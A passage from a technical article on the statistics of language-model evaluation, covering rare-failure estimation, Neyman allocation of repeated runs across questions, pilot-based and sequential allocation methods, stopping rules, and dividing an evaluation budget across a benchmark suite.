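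$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x_j)\frac{P(x_j)}{Q(x_j)}.$$

Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal activations towards harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the choice of questions. The researchers used nine templates based on GSM8K, each with about 100,000 versions of one school mathematics problem. To filter out occasional slips, they took the most common of $K$ answers to each problem and counted a failure if that answer was wrong. The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. For example, in a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

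Their method finds such patterns automatically:

1. Draw a batch of problems, with every version equally likely, and find the failures.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in failed problems.
3. Repeat for ten rounds, moving gradually towards the problems that cause failures.
4. Mix in some uniform sampling, so that no failure can get an extreme weight, and estimate the failure rate with the formula above.

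For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template about fruit harvests, this method needed up to 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling when each result was the most common of 16 answers. When each result was the most common of four, failures were less concentrated and the method needed almost as many problems as uniform sampling. It also needed almost as many on a template about popcorn, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out.

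The method could distinguish between models that would score the same on an ordinary test. On a template about fish, with 16 answers per problem, the most common answer had a failure rate of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Single answers fail more often.

Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because they found no failures in 100,000 problems, using the most common of eight answers:

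| Model | Templates left out |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 1 (mist crossing a city), 3 (students' hobbies), 5 (a drink recipe), 6 (fruit harvests) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1, 3, 5, 7 (juggling balls), 8 (objects on trays) |

The method cannot improve its sampling in such cases, because a batch without failures leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged. Other methods look for warning signs before a failure occurs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to identify unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, and use more of the budget to continue those. These methods can also fail on rare cases. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one method that searches for failure-triggering inputs often finds none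 for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 0.001%. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues estimated from observed failures was 0.017%. For pairs without failures, they give an upper limit of 0.00053% at 99% confidence, based on a million draws. But the draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per problem, so they were not a million independent tests of the model. With 100,000 independent results and no failures, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.0053%, which is too high to establish five nines. Establishing it would take about 530,000 independent results without a failure.

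## Dividing runs among the questions of one benchmark

An evaluator limited to 1,000 answers from a model could ask 1,000 questions once each or 100 questions ten times each. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of the population score, as long as adding questions requires no extra resources. If the set of questions is fixed, the evaluator can still gain precision by running some questions more often than others.

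### More questions or more runs

With a fixed number of answers $A = NR$, the variance of the population score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(v+\frac{w}{R}\right)=\frac{Rv+w}{A}.$$

This grows with $R$, so one run per question is best. With $w=0.15$ and $v=0.09$, as in the earlier 100-question example, the standard error is 1.5 points for 1,000 questions answered once and 3.2 points for 100 questions answered ten times.

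But good questions are rarely free, because somebody has to write them and check the answers. Zhou and colleagues include this cost. Let $c_p$ be the cost of obtaining one question and $c_g$ the cost of one answer. A test with $N$ questions and $R$ runs then costs $B = N(c_p + Rc_g)$. Solving this for $N$ and substituting it into the variance gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(v+\frac{w}{R}\right)(c_p+Rc_g)=\frac{1}{B}\left(vc_p+wc_g+Rvc_g+\frac{wc_p}{R}\right).$$

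Only the last two terms depend on $R$. One rises with $R$ and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{w\,c_p}{v\,c_g}}.$$

Suppose a question costs \$20 to write and check, an answer costs \$0.50, and the budget is \$2,400. With the same variances as before, $R^*$ is 8.2:

| Runs per question | Questions the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
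| 1 | 117 | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 109 | 3.4 points |
| 8 | 100 | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 85 | 3.4 points |
| 30 | 68 | 3.7 points |

Halving or doubling the number of runs from the optimum barely matters, so rough guesses of the costs and variances are good enough.

For the LeetCode problems, where $w/v$ is about 0.28, five runs are optimal if a problem costs as much as 88 answers. Because runs come in whole numbers, going from $R$ to $R+1$ runs helps only if $c_p/c_g$ is above $R(R+1)v/w$, so a second run is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about 7 answers. Zhou and colleagues give a lower threshold of about 3.5 answers, the point at which $R^*$ passes 1.

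In a comparison of two models, the question variance of the difference, $\omega^2$, replaces $v$, and the average of the two run variances replaces $w$:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{(w_A+w_B)\,c_p}{2\,\omega^2 c_g}}.$$

The best number of runs per task can be very different for scoring one model and for comparing two. In Wang's results for versions of a model saved during training, the variance ceiling on SWE-bench Verified was 1.5 for a single score and about 75 for the difference between two scores. If adding a task uses as much of the budget as ten attempts at it, the best number of runs per task is 2 for scoring one version and 19 for comparing two.

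When a dataset is too large to run in full, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend asking at least three differently worded versions of each question and including as many questions as the budget allows. In the 100-question example, collecting three answers per question instead of one, on the same budget, would raise the variance of the population score by 75% if the wordings add no variation of their own. Jo and Wilson accept a higher variance because they want the score to reflect many wordings. An evaluator who only wants an interval for the population score doesn't need the repeats, because the spread of single-run marks already includes both $v$ and $w$.

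An evaluator can't add questions to a fixed benchmark. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so only more runs can make a model's score on those questions more precise. The evaluator can still choose which questions to run more often.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose question $i$ gets $n_i$ runs, and the score is the average of the questions' pass rates. Its variance around the fixed-benchmark score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N^2\,n_i}.$$

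Let $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ be the standard deviation of a single answer to question $i$. One more run of that question lowers the variance of the score by roughly $\sigma_i^2/(N^2n_i^2)$. If this reduction is larger for one question than for another, moving a run from the second question to the first lowers the variance. The best division therefore makes $\sigma_i/n_i$ equal for all questions, so the number of runs for each question is proportional to its $\sigma_i$. This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it for surveys in 1934.

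Here is how it divides 27 runs among three questions:

| Pass probability | $\sigma_i$ | Equal division | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 9 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 9 | 3 |

The standard error falls from 6.6 to 5.8 points. Equal division would require 35 runs to reach the lower figure. The variance of a single answer is 25 times as large for the hardest question as for the easiest, but the hardest gets only five times as many runs because each extra run of a question reduces the error less than the one before.

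When questions get different numbers of runs, pooling the answers gives the wrong score. In this example the true average is 80%, but the pooled share of correct answers would average 69%, because more than half of the answers come from the hardest question.

Relative to equal division, Neyman allocation multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{w}.$$

If a share $f$ of the questions are equally noisy and the model's answers to the rest never change, this ratio is $f$. The gain is therefore large when a few questions cause most of the noise, and there is no gain when all questions are equally noisy.

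Runs can be divided between two models in the same way, with each model's share proportional to $\sqrt{w}$. In the LeetCode test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had about twice the run variance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it should get 1.4 times as many runs. However, this would reduce the variance of the difference between their scores by only 3% compared with an equal split, so it is hardly worth doing.

Questions can also differ in how much compute each run takes, since some need much longer answers. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) accounts for this by dividing each question's share of the runs by the square root of the compute per run. A question that takes four times as much compute per run as an equally noisy one gets half as many runs.

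### Why a pilot can mislead

The evaluator doesn't know the pass probabilities in advance, but can run a pilot first. In Jo and Wilson's two-step procedure, the evaluator collects the same small number of answers to every question, calculates each question's standard deviation, and then divides the remaining answers among the questions in proportion to their standard deviations. They designed the procedure for answers to different wordings of a question, but it works the same way for repeated runs of one wording.

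The weakness is that a question the model passes in every pilot run has an observed standard deviation of zero, so it gets no further runs. If the model has a 0.9 probability of passing a question, it will pass all four of four pilot runs 66% of the time. The method then treats the question as if the model could never fail it, although the question is as noisy as the second one in the example above.

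This also biases the score. Suppose the evaluator gives 12 more runs only to questions with mixed pilot results, then averages all the answers to each question. If the model passes a question 90% of the time, a perfect pilot leaves that question's score at 100%, while after a mixed pilot the extra runs raise the score back towards 90%. The question therefore scores about 95% on average. The bias is downward for questions the model usually fails, so the procedure tends to overstate high benchmark scores and understate low ones.

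Morikawa and colleagues simulated how much a plug-in pilot can increase the error of an estimate. They used between 100 and 2,000 labels to estimate the overall error rate on a large pool of test cases, which fell into five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. The mean squared error of a two-stage plug-in rule was 4 to 38 times that of an allocation based on the true variances. It was 5 to 79 times as large for a rule that chose each new case from the latest estimates, but only 1.4 to 1.5 times as large when the labels were divided equally.

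### A pilot that shares information between questions

In September 2026, Shen, Li and colleagues tested a more careful version on an unusually large set of answers in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*. They ran six Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 18 groups of questions from mathematics, science, programming and general-knowledge benchmarks. Each group had 19 to 100 questions, for a total of 1,418. Every model answered every question 1,024 times at a temperature of 0.6, which produced 8.7 million answers and took about 17 days' worth of computing on a machine with eight graphics cards.

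The researchers had 1,024 answers per question, so they knew each pass probability closely enough to calculate how well any division of the runs would perform. They left out one of the 108 pairs of model and question group, the smallest model on the biology questions of GPQA-Diamond, because its result on each question was the same all 1,024 times.

Their method works as follows:

1. Before the test, choose the size of the pilot and the weight $\lambda$ that its results will have in the final score. Both depend only on the number of questions and the budget. For 30 questions and an average budget of 32 runs per question, the pilot has 10 runs and $\lambda$ is 0.29.
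2. Run every question the same number of times, $m$, and count the passes, $S_i$.
3. Use the results from all the questions to estimate the average pass probability and how widely the pass probabilities are spread, assuming that they follow a Beta distribution.
4. Combine this with each question's own results to estimate its variance $p_i(1-p_i)$.
5. Give every question one new run, then assign the remaining runs one at a time, always to the question where another run would reduce the estimated variance of the score most.
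6. Carry out these runs and average the new pass rates over the questions. The final score is $\lambda$ times the pilot average plus $1-\lambda$ times the new average.

The fourth step solves the problem of the perfect pilot. If $\xi$ is the average pass probability and $\delta$ the spread, the estimated variance of a question is

$$\frac{(\xi\kappa+S_i)\,\big((1-\xi)\kappa+m-S_i\big)}{(\kappa+m)(\kappa+m+1)},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},$$

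averaged over the values of $\xi$ and $\delta$ that are plausible given the pilot. The spread $\delta$ is the ICC under another name, since the question variance in this model is $\delta\,\xi(1-\xi)$.

For example, with four pilot runs, an average pass probability of 0.6 and an ICC of 0.5, a question passed all four times is assigned about 54% as many new runs as one passed twice. With an ICC of 0.9, it is assigned 21% as many, because a question passed in every pilot run is then more likely to be one the model always passes. A plug-in rule would assign this question no new runs in either case.

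The sixth step removes the bias. Every question gets at least one new run, and the weight doesn't depend on the results, so the pilot's answers can't affect how much they count.

### What the method gained

The table shows the average variance over the 107 pairs, as a percentage of the variance with equal division. The last column is for an evaluator who already knows every pass probability:

| Runs per question | Plug-in pilot | Shared-information pilot | Known pass probabilities |
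|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

Shen and colleagues' method reduced the variance by 12.8% at the smallest budget and 33.6% at the largest, which lowered the standard error by about 7% and 19%. Perfect knowledge of each question's noise would have reduced the variance by about 60%, the same as if only 40% of the questions had any noise.

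Part of the shortfall comes from the pilot. With 32 runs per question, the evaluator uses the first ten on every question equally, and even a perfect division of the other 22 would reduce the variance by only about half. The actual reduction was 27%, and the rest of the shortfall comes from misjudging which questions are noisy.

The plug-in pilot did better here than in the simulations by Morikawa and colleagues, mainly because it hardly adapted. Shen and colleagues chose its settings afterwards to suit the same data, and the best settings used 27 to 29 of 32 runs on an even pilot. They also tested a version that never treats a question as noiseless and estimates each question's noise separately. They chose its settings afterwards too, and it reduced the variance by 10.4% at the smallest budget and 33.0% at the largest. Most of the gain over the plug-in rule may therefore come from not mistaking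 noisy questions for noiseless ones, and a smaller part from sharing information between questions.

The method beat equal division for every pair at 8 and 64 runs, and for all but one at 16 and 32. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B on 100 questions from MATH, where the variance was 2.4% higher at 16 runs and 0.4% higher at 32. The model's pass probability was below 0.2 or above 0.8 on 96 of those questions. Knowing the exact probabilities would still have reduced the variance by 23%, but a short pilot couldn't reliably distinguish a probability of, say, 0.95 from one of 0.999. A 2.4% increase in variance widens the interval by only about 1%, so the risk in trying the method seems small.

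All six models come from one family, and the results depend on the assumption that answers are independent. The method also makes it harder to detect shifts that affect a whole run, because these show up in the spread of run totals and only the pilot has complete runs.

### AIME 2024 as a worked case

With 32 runs of each of the 30 questions in AIME 2024, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.5-4B is ±1.85 points. This implies a run variance of about 0.086, so narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 110 runs of each question. For the DeepSeek models that Zhu and colleagues tested on the same questions, the same precision would take between about 104 and 165 runs.

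Qwen has a pass probability below 0.2 on ten of the questions and above 0.8 on eleven. The remaining nine cause most of the noise. At the same total budget, the method of Shen and colleagues narrows the interval to ±1.70 points, and perfect knowledge of the pass probabilities would narrow it to ±1.49. With a budget of 64 runs per question, the method reduces the variance by 20%. If that reduction holds for larger budgets, the method would reach ±1 point with about 88 runs per question instead of 110. That saving is useful, but 88 runs per question is still far more than most evaluators do.

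### The time it takes

The evaluator can't allocate the remaining runs until the last pilot result arrives, and some answers take much longer than others, which can leave machines idle. Shen and colleagues therefore start likely second-stage runs before the pilot finishes, then discard those that the final allocation doesn't include. This wasted 2.2% of the computation at 8 runs per question and almost none at 64.

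They decide in advance which answers will count. If an answer that finished early could replace a slower one, the score would favour quick answers, which may be right more or less often than slow ones.

The alternative is to keep equal division and simply do more runs. The table compares the extra time for the same precision, relative to equal division at the original budget:

| Runs per question | More runs, equal division | Pilot, then wait | Pilot with early starts |
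|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8% | 33.7% | 11.2% |
| 16 | 13.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| 32 | 28.0% | 13.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.8% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

At 8 runs per question, adding more runs is faster than using a pilot. From 16 runs, the pilot with early starts is clearly better, and from 32, even the simple pilot that waits is worth using. The comparison slightly favours equal division because the researchers rounded its number of runs down.

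These times exclude grading, so the wait for pilot results could be much longer when a person or a slow test program marks the answers. The times also come from one hardware set-up, with one measurement for each pair and budget.

### Choosing each run separately

TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues propose, has no separate pilot stage after a few initial samples. Instead it picks every new sample in turn:

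1. For each group, draw a variance at random from the values that are plausible given the results so far.
2. Work out which group would benefit most from another sample if these variances were true.
3. Take one sample from that group, update its range of plausible variances and start again.

A group with few samples has a wide range of plausible variances, so the variance drawn for it is sometimes high enough that it gets another sample. This prevents the method from abandoning a group after a few identical results, as the plug-in rule can. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the division eventually approaches Neyman allocation. In their simulation with error rates from 2% to 35%, the mean squared error was at most 14% above that of the ideal division.

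They found the same with real data, using a program that classifies online comments. They split the comments into five groups by the program's confidence. The program's error rate was 31% in the least confident group and 2% in the most confident group. With 2,000 labels, the ideal division gave 703 to the least confident group, TS-Neyman gave 695, and the rule that followed the latest estimates gave 1,506.

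Shen and colleagues adapted TS-Neyman to repeated runs by treating each question as its own group. Its mean squared error was 88.6% of that with equal division at 8 runs per question and 67.2% at 64. Both results were slightly worse than those of their own two-stage method, even though they chose TS-Neyman's settings afterwards. Speed is a stronger reason to prefer the two-stage method. With 30 questions, 32 runs each and two initial runs per question, TS-Neyman makes 900 decisions in sequence, and it can make each one only after the previous answer has been graded. It suits cases where samples arrive one at a time anyway, such as ratings by a single expert.

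Morikawa and colleagues also warn that a division chosen for the overall average can leave important groups with very few samples, so they recommend a minimum for each group. The same applies to a benchmark whose subject scores matter separately, or to a safety test where the evaluator wants to know about particular requests.

### Letting a smaller model choose the questions

When grading is the main expense, an evaluator may want to grade only some of the questions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to help choose them. The smaller model answers every question ten times, and the researchers measure how much its answers differ in meaning. They put the questions with ten matching answers in one group and divide the rest into four groups by how much the answers vary. They then grade the larger model's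 answers to a random sample from each group, taking more questions from groups where the smaller model was less consistent.

On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than a simple random sample to reach the same precision (22.9% fewer on average). On a cleaned version of MMLU, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of a random sample's. Knowing the larger model's actual variance in each group would have lowered this only to 82.8%, so a better allocation between these groups would gain almost nothing. The groups themselves limit the improvement, because each still mixes questions that the larger model gets right with questions it gets wrong.

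Liu and colleagues also keep the allocation cautious by adding 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5. Apart from rounding, no group can therefore get more than 1.67 times as many graded answers per question as another.

The saving does not account for the small model's work. On MMLU-Pro, that model has to produce about 120,000 answers so that the evaluator can grade 266 instead of 340. That makes sense if experts do the grading, but not if a program can grade the answers for almost nothing.

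This method reduces the number of questions but not the number of runs per question. One could in principle also use a small model to choose which questions to repeat, but its results may vary between runs on questions that a larger model always passes. A pilot with the model under test avoids that problem.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

An evaluator can also leave the total number of runs open. Hariri and colleagues propose recalculating an interval as runs come in and stopping once it reaches a chosen width. They start by treating every pass probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each question. After $S_i$ passes in $R$ runs, the estimate for question $i$ is

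$$q_i=\frac{S_i+1}{R+2},$$

and the score is the average of these, with variance

$$\frac{1}{N^2(R+3)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(1-q_i).$$

This variance is never zero, so a few runs that happen to agree can't end the test immediately, although they could with a plug-in estimate.

However, the starting assumption pulls the estimate for every question towards 50%, and the effect on a whole benchmark can be large. If a model passes the same 27 of 30 questions in each of four runs, its average is 90%, but the formula gives 76.7%, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 82%. Hariri and colleagues prove that this estimate ranks models in the same order as the plain average, but that holds only if all models have the same number of runs, and a stopping rule may give them different numbers. A model that averages 80% after 4 runs would get 70%, and one that averages 75% after 20 runs would get 72.7%, so the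 model with the lower average would rank higher.

The evaluator can fix this by reporting the plain average and multiplying the standard error by $(R+2)/R$. For the model above, that gives 90% ± 7.6 points. This interval is cautious, since it would take 35 runs to narrow to ±1 point even if the model's answers never changed. Estimating the spread of pass probabilities from all the questions together, as Shen and colleagues do, should let the evaluator stop earlier, because 30 questions with unchanging answers are good evidence that the model is consistent.

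The number of runs needed also depends on the rule for declaring a winner. Hariri and colleagues suggest not declaring one while the two models' intervals overlap, but they also give a formula for confidence in the models' order, based on the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the models are equally noisy, separating their 95% intervals takes nearly three times as many runs as reaching 95% confidence with the formula.

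A complete ranking can take even longer to settle. In the least favourable resamplings of the 80 runs, the order of eleven models took 68 to 78 runs to settle on three mathematics competitions. With 20 models, it didn't settle within 80 runs on any of the three. Running only the models that can't yet be separated from their neighbours in the ranking would save most of that effort, and allowing ties would save the rest.

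Results from an earlier version of a model could reduce the number of runs further. Hariri and colleagues simulated this with eight invented models and random updates. Adding the old results to the new ones made the ranking more accurate when each updated model had only a few runs. But when they included 16 runs of each old model, the ranking became less accurate than one based on the new runs alone once enough new runs had accumulated. An evaluator can avoid this risk by using the old results only to decide how often to run each question and calculating the score from the new answers alone.

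## Dividing an evaluation budget across a suite of benchmarks

An evaluator who tests a model on several benchmarks has to choose how many times to run each one. Benchmarks can differ greatly in size, noise and cost, so running them all the same number of times usually wastes money.

### How many runs evaluators use

Published run counts depend mostly on the benchmark, not the model. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and on mock AIME problems, and 8 times on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. When it compared companies' servers, it did only 4 runs on GPQA-Diamond to save money. The model developer Liquid AI specifies five attempts per question in its benchmark descriptions *GPQA Diamond* and *MATH-500*, although GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and MATH-500 has 500.

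The standard commands for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Terminal-Bench 4.1 also make five attempts at each task. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of that version, reports a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from five attempts at each of 89 tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists one, three or five runs for each of the nine benchmarks in its index. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each Terminal-Bench 4.0 task.

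*MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new mathematics competitions, collected four answers per question from every model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project now varies the number of attempts by benchmark and model, but it doesn't give a rule for choosing the number. Five models' scores on the September and October 2026 editions of MathArena's research questions are consistent with two attempts per question. GPT-6 Astra apparently made three attempts at each question in an August test with false statements.

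A fixed number of runs gives some models more precise scores than others. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the margin is ±2.0 points for Claude Fable 5 with the Claude Code scaffold and ±2.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's own scaffold. If these are 95% margins for run noise, the run variances are about 0.05 and 0.10, and Gemini would need 11 runs to match Claude's precision from five. On GPQA-Diamond, 16 runs would be enough for only two of the four DeepSeek models that Zhu and colleagues tested, by their standard of 1 point at 90% confidence.

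A published margin of error may also depend little on the number of runs. Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 points for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over 16 runs. Variation between runs could contribute a standard error of at most 0.9 points, so nearly all of the 3 points must come from the choice of questions. Anthropic had reported 65% for the same model. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, which more runs would not remove.

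Setting the number of runs from measured noise is an older idea. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, describe a competition that measures how long hardware and software take to train a model to a fixed quality. Training time varies between runs, so they studied reference implementations to set the number of runs for each type of task. Vision tasks need 5 runs, so that 90% of results from the same system are within 5%. All other tasks need 10 runs, which puts 90% of results within only 10%. Each entrant drops the fastest and slowest times and averages the rest.

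If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, training times vary about 2.8 times as much on the other tasks as on vision tasks, and reaching the same 5% error on them would take about 40 runs. The rule therefore allows less precision on tasks that need more runs. Like the recipe in *ReliableEval*, it also depends on everything tested being about as noisy as the reference.

### The most precise suite average for the money

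Suppose an evaluator reports a weighted average over the suite. Benchmark $b$ has weight $a_b$, with the weights adding up to 1. It has $N_b$ questions, run variance $w_b$ and $R_b$ runs, and each answer costs $c_b$. The variance of the average due to run noise and the total cost are

$$\sum_b \frac{a_b^2\,w_b}{N_bR_b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_b N_bR_bc_b.$$

One more run of benchmark $b$ lowers the variance by roughly $a_b^2w_b/(N_bR_b^2)$ and costs $N_bc_b$. As with the questions of one benchmark, the best division makes the reduction per unit of cost equal for all benchmarks, which gives

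$$R_b\;\propto\;\frac{a_b}{N_b}\sqrt{\frac{w_b}{c_b}}.$$

A benchmark's share of runs doubles if its weight doubles and halves if its answers become four times as expensive. If each benchmark's weight is proportional to its number of questions, $N_b$ cancels out and a small benchmark gets no extra runs for being small.

The formula can also be written as $R_b \propto a_bs_b/\sqrt{C_b}$, where $s_b$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and $C_b$ is the cost of a complete run. This version also works when errors affect a whole run at once.

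Take a suite of three equally weighted benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Run variance | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Short questions | 500 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Agent tasks | 100 | 0.15 | 25 |

Here are five ways to divide the runs, with the standard error of the suite average from run noise:

| Competition runs | Short-question runs | Agent runs | Total cost | Standard error |
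|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3,030 | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3,120 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 3,600 | 1.4 points |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6,060 | 1.7 points |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 6,040 | 1.1 points |

With one run of everything, the competition problems account for 66% of the variance but only 1% of the cost. Running them three more times makes the average as stable as running the whole suite twice, at about half the total cost. After 20 runs of the competition problems, the agent tasks account for 80% of the remaining variance, so further spending should go mainly to the agent tasks.

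The formula gives 13.6 competition runs and 0.8 short-question runs for every agent run. With a budget of 3,600, even a division that allowed fractional runs would barely improve on the 1.4 points in the table. If the formula gives less than one run, the evaluator should still do a complete run, because leaving out questions would add question variance to the score.

These standard errors are for the fixed-benchmark scores. If the model's accuracy is 50% on all three benchmarks, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 2.6 points to the population average, regardless of the number of runs. With 20 runs of the competition problems, the total standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for one run of each benchmark. Most of the remaining error comes from having only 30 competition problems, so adding problems would reduce it more than adding runs.

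The index that Artificial Analysis publishes allows a check on a real suite. The table covers the eight benchmarks that it scores as averages. The last column applies the formula as if every benchmark had the same run variance and cost per answer, scaled to give Terminal-Bench-Science its actual three runs:

| Benchmark | Questions | Weight | Actual runs | Runs by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
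| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 10% | 5 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 3 | 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 3 | 2.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 3 | 1.6 |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.7 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 657 | 5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | 1 | 0.1 |

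The actual numbers of runs follow the formula fairly well except for GDP.pdf. Five runs of GDP.pdf would be right for the index if an attempt at a Terminal-Bench-Science task cost about 50 times as much as an answer about a document. That could be roughly true, since the agent works through many steps and GDP.pdf needs only one reply. Artificial Analysis also halved the weight of GDP.pdf in October 2026, which halves the number of runs it should get. A company that publishes each benchmark's score separately may still want the extra runs to make the GDP.pdf score more stable.

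### Other aims need other divisions

If the evaluator wants equally precise scores on every benchmark, the weights and costs no longer affect the number of runs. For ±3 points at 95% confidence, the required-runs formula gives 15 runs of the competition problems, 1 of the short questions and 7 of the agent tasks. This costs 18,450, about five times as much as 20 runs of the competition problems and one of each of the others. The agent tasks account for 95% of the cost. An evaluator who can't afford this could accept a wider tolerance on the agent tasks, as MLPerf does for its more variable tasks.

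The precision needed to rank models correctly depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose two equally noisy models differ by 5 points on the suite average. The better model comes out ahead 93% of the time with one run of each benchmark, and 99% of the time with 20 competition runs. For a 1-point gap, the figures are 62% and 69%. Getting the order right 95% of the time would cost about 40,000 per model for the 1-point gap and 3,060 for the 5-point gap. It is therefore cheaper to start with a few runs of every model and add more only for models whose scores are close.

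More runs can't resolve differences in how benchmarks rank models. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini found that model rankings vary substantially between the subjects of MMLU. Rankings can also differ between the benchmarks in a suite, so the overall ranking can depend on how the benchmarks are weighted, even if every score is exact. Mattson and colleagues decided against a single summary score for MLPerf partly because no set of weights would suit all of its users.

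A developer checking for a small gain may not need the whole suite. The formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use to compare agents gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% level. Here are the results if the gain is 2 points on every benchmark:

| Test | Runs of each version | Cost per version |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problems only | 131 | 3,930 |
| Short questions only | 8 | 4,000 |
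| Agent tasks only | 59 | 147,500 |
| Suite average | 98 competition, 7 short-question, 9 agent | 28,940 |

The short questions are the best choice here. They cost about the same as the competition problems, and a gain measured on 500 questions is better evidence that the model has improved on similar questions than a gain measured on 30. The agent tasks would be the cheapest test only if the gain on them were more than six times as large. However, a developer who tests only on short questions learns nothing directly about agent tasks, and a change in training could easily improve performance on one and harm it on the other.

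### Different numbers of runs for different models

Models can also differ greatly in price. Dekoninck and colleagues give expected costs per problem from \$0.41 for DeepSeek V4.1 to \$11.49 for Gemini 4 Argon. The cheapest way to estimate the difference between two models to a given precision is to give each a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{w/c}$, where $w$ is the model's run variance and $c$ is its cost per run. If the run variances are equal, DeepSeek gets 5.3 times as many runs as Gemini, and the evaluation costs 32% less than it would with the same number of runs for each model. The saving is only 9% for the two highest-scoring models, GPT-6.1 Sol at \$1.07 and Claude Opus 5.5 at \$3.92.

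The confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores must account for the run noise of both, so extra runs of the cheaper model soon do little to narrow it. If one model has a single run and the other has 100, the error in the difference is almost the same as if the second model's score were known exactly.

Models with few runs are also more likely to appear at the top or bottom of a ranking by chance. Suppose that five models have one run each, five others have nine runs each, and all ten are equally good. If one run has a standard error of 3 points, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 1 point. One of the single-run models would then rank first about 87% of the time. An evaluator should therefore give a new leader at least as many runs as the models below it before announcing the result.

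Some platforms save money by not running every model on every benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues do this, and use the available results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They predict the missing scores from these estimates and average them with the observed scores, so that each model's average covers the same benchmarks. However, repeating runs on the observed benchmarks doesn't remove errors in the predictions. If a model is unusually weak at formal proofs, for example, predictions based on its other mathematics results may be too high.

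Deciding when to stop by looking at the score biases the result. Suppose an evaluator runs the 30 competition problems once and stops if the score is above the model's true average. Otherwise, the evaluator does a second run and reports the average of the two. The reported score is too high on average because only low first scores are averaged with a second run. With a run variance of 0.10, one run has a standard error of 5.8 points, and the bias is 1.2 points. The same bias occurs if a developer repeats only disappointing results, even if every run is valid.

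Stopping when the interval is narrow enough is much safer, but it can still bias the score slightly. When a model has high accuracy, a lucky set of runs contains fewer errors, which lowers the estimated run variance, so the evaluator stops sooner. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias in their two-stage method by deciding in advance how much the first batch of runs will count in the final score.

### Choosing better benchmarks instead of adding runs

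An evaluator can also replace or shorten a noisy benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for developers who train small models to decide how to train a large one. They define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores across the last few versions saved during training, divided by the average of those scores.

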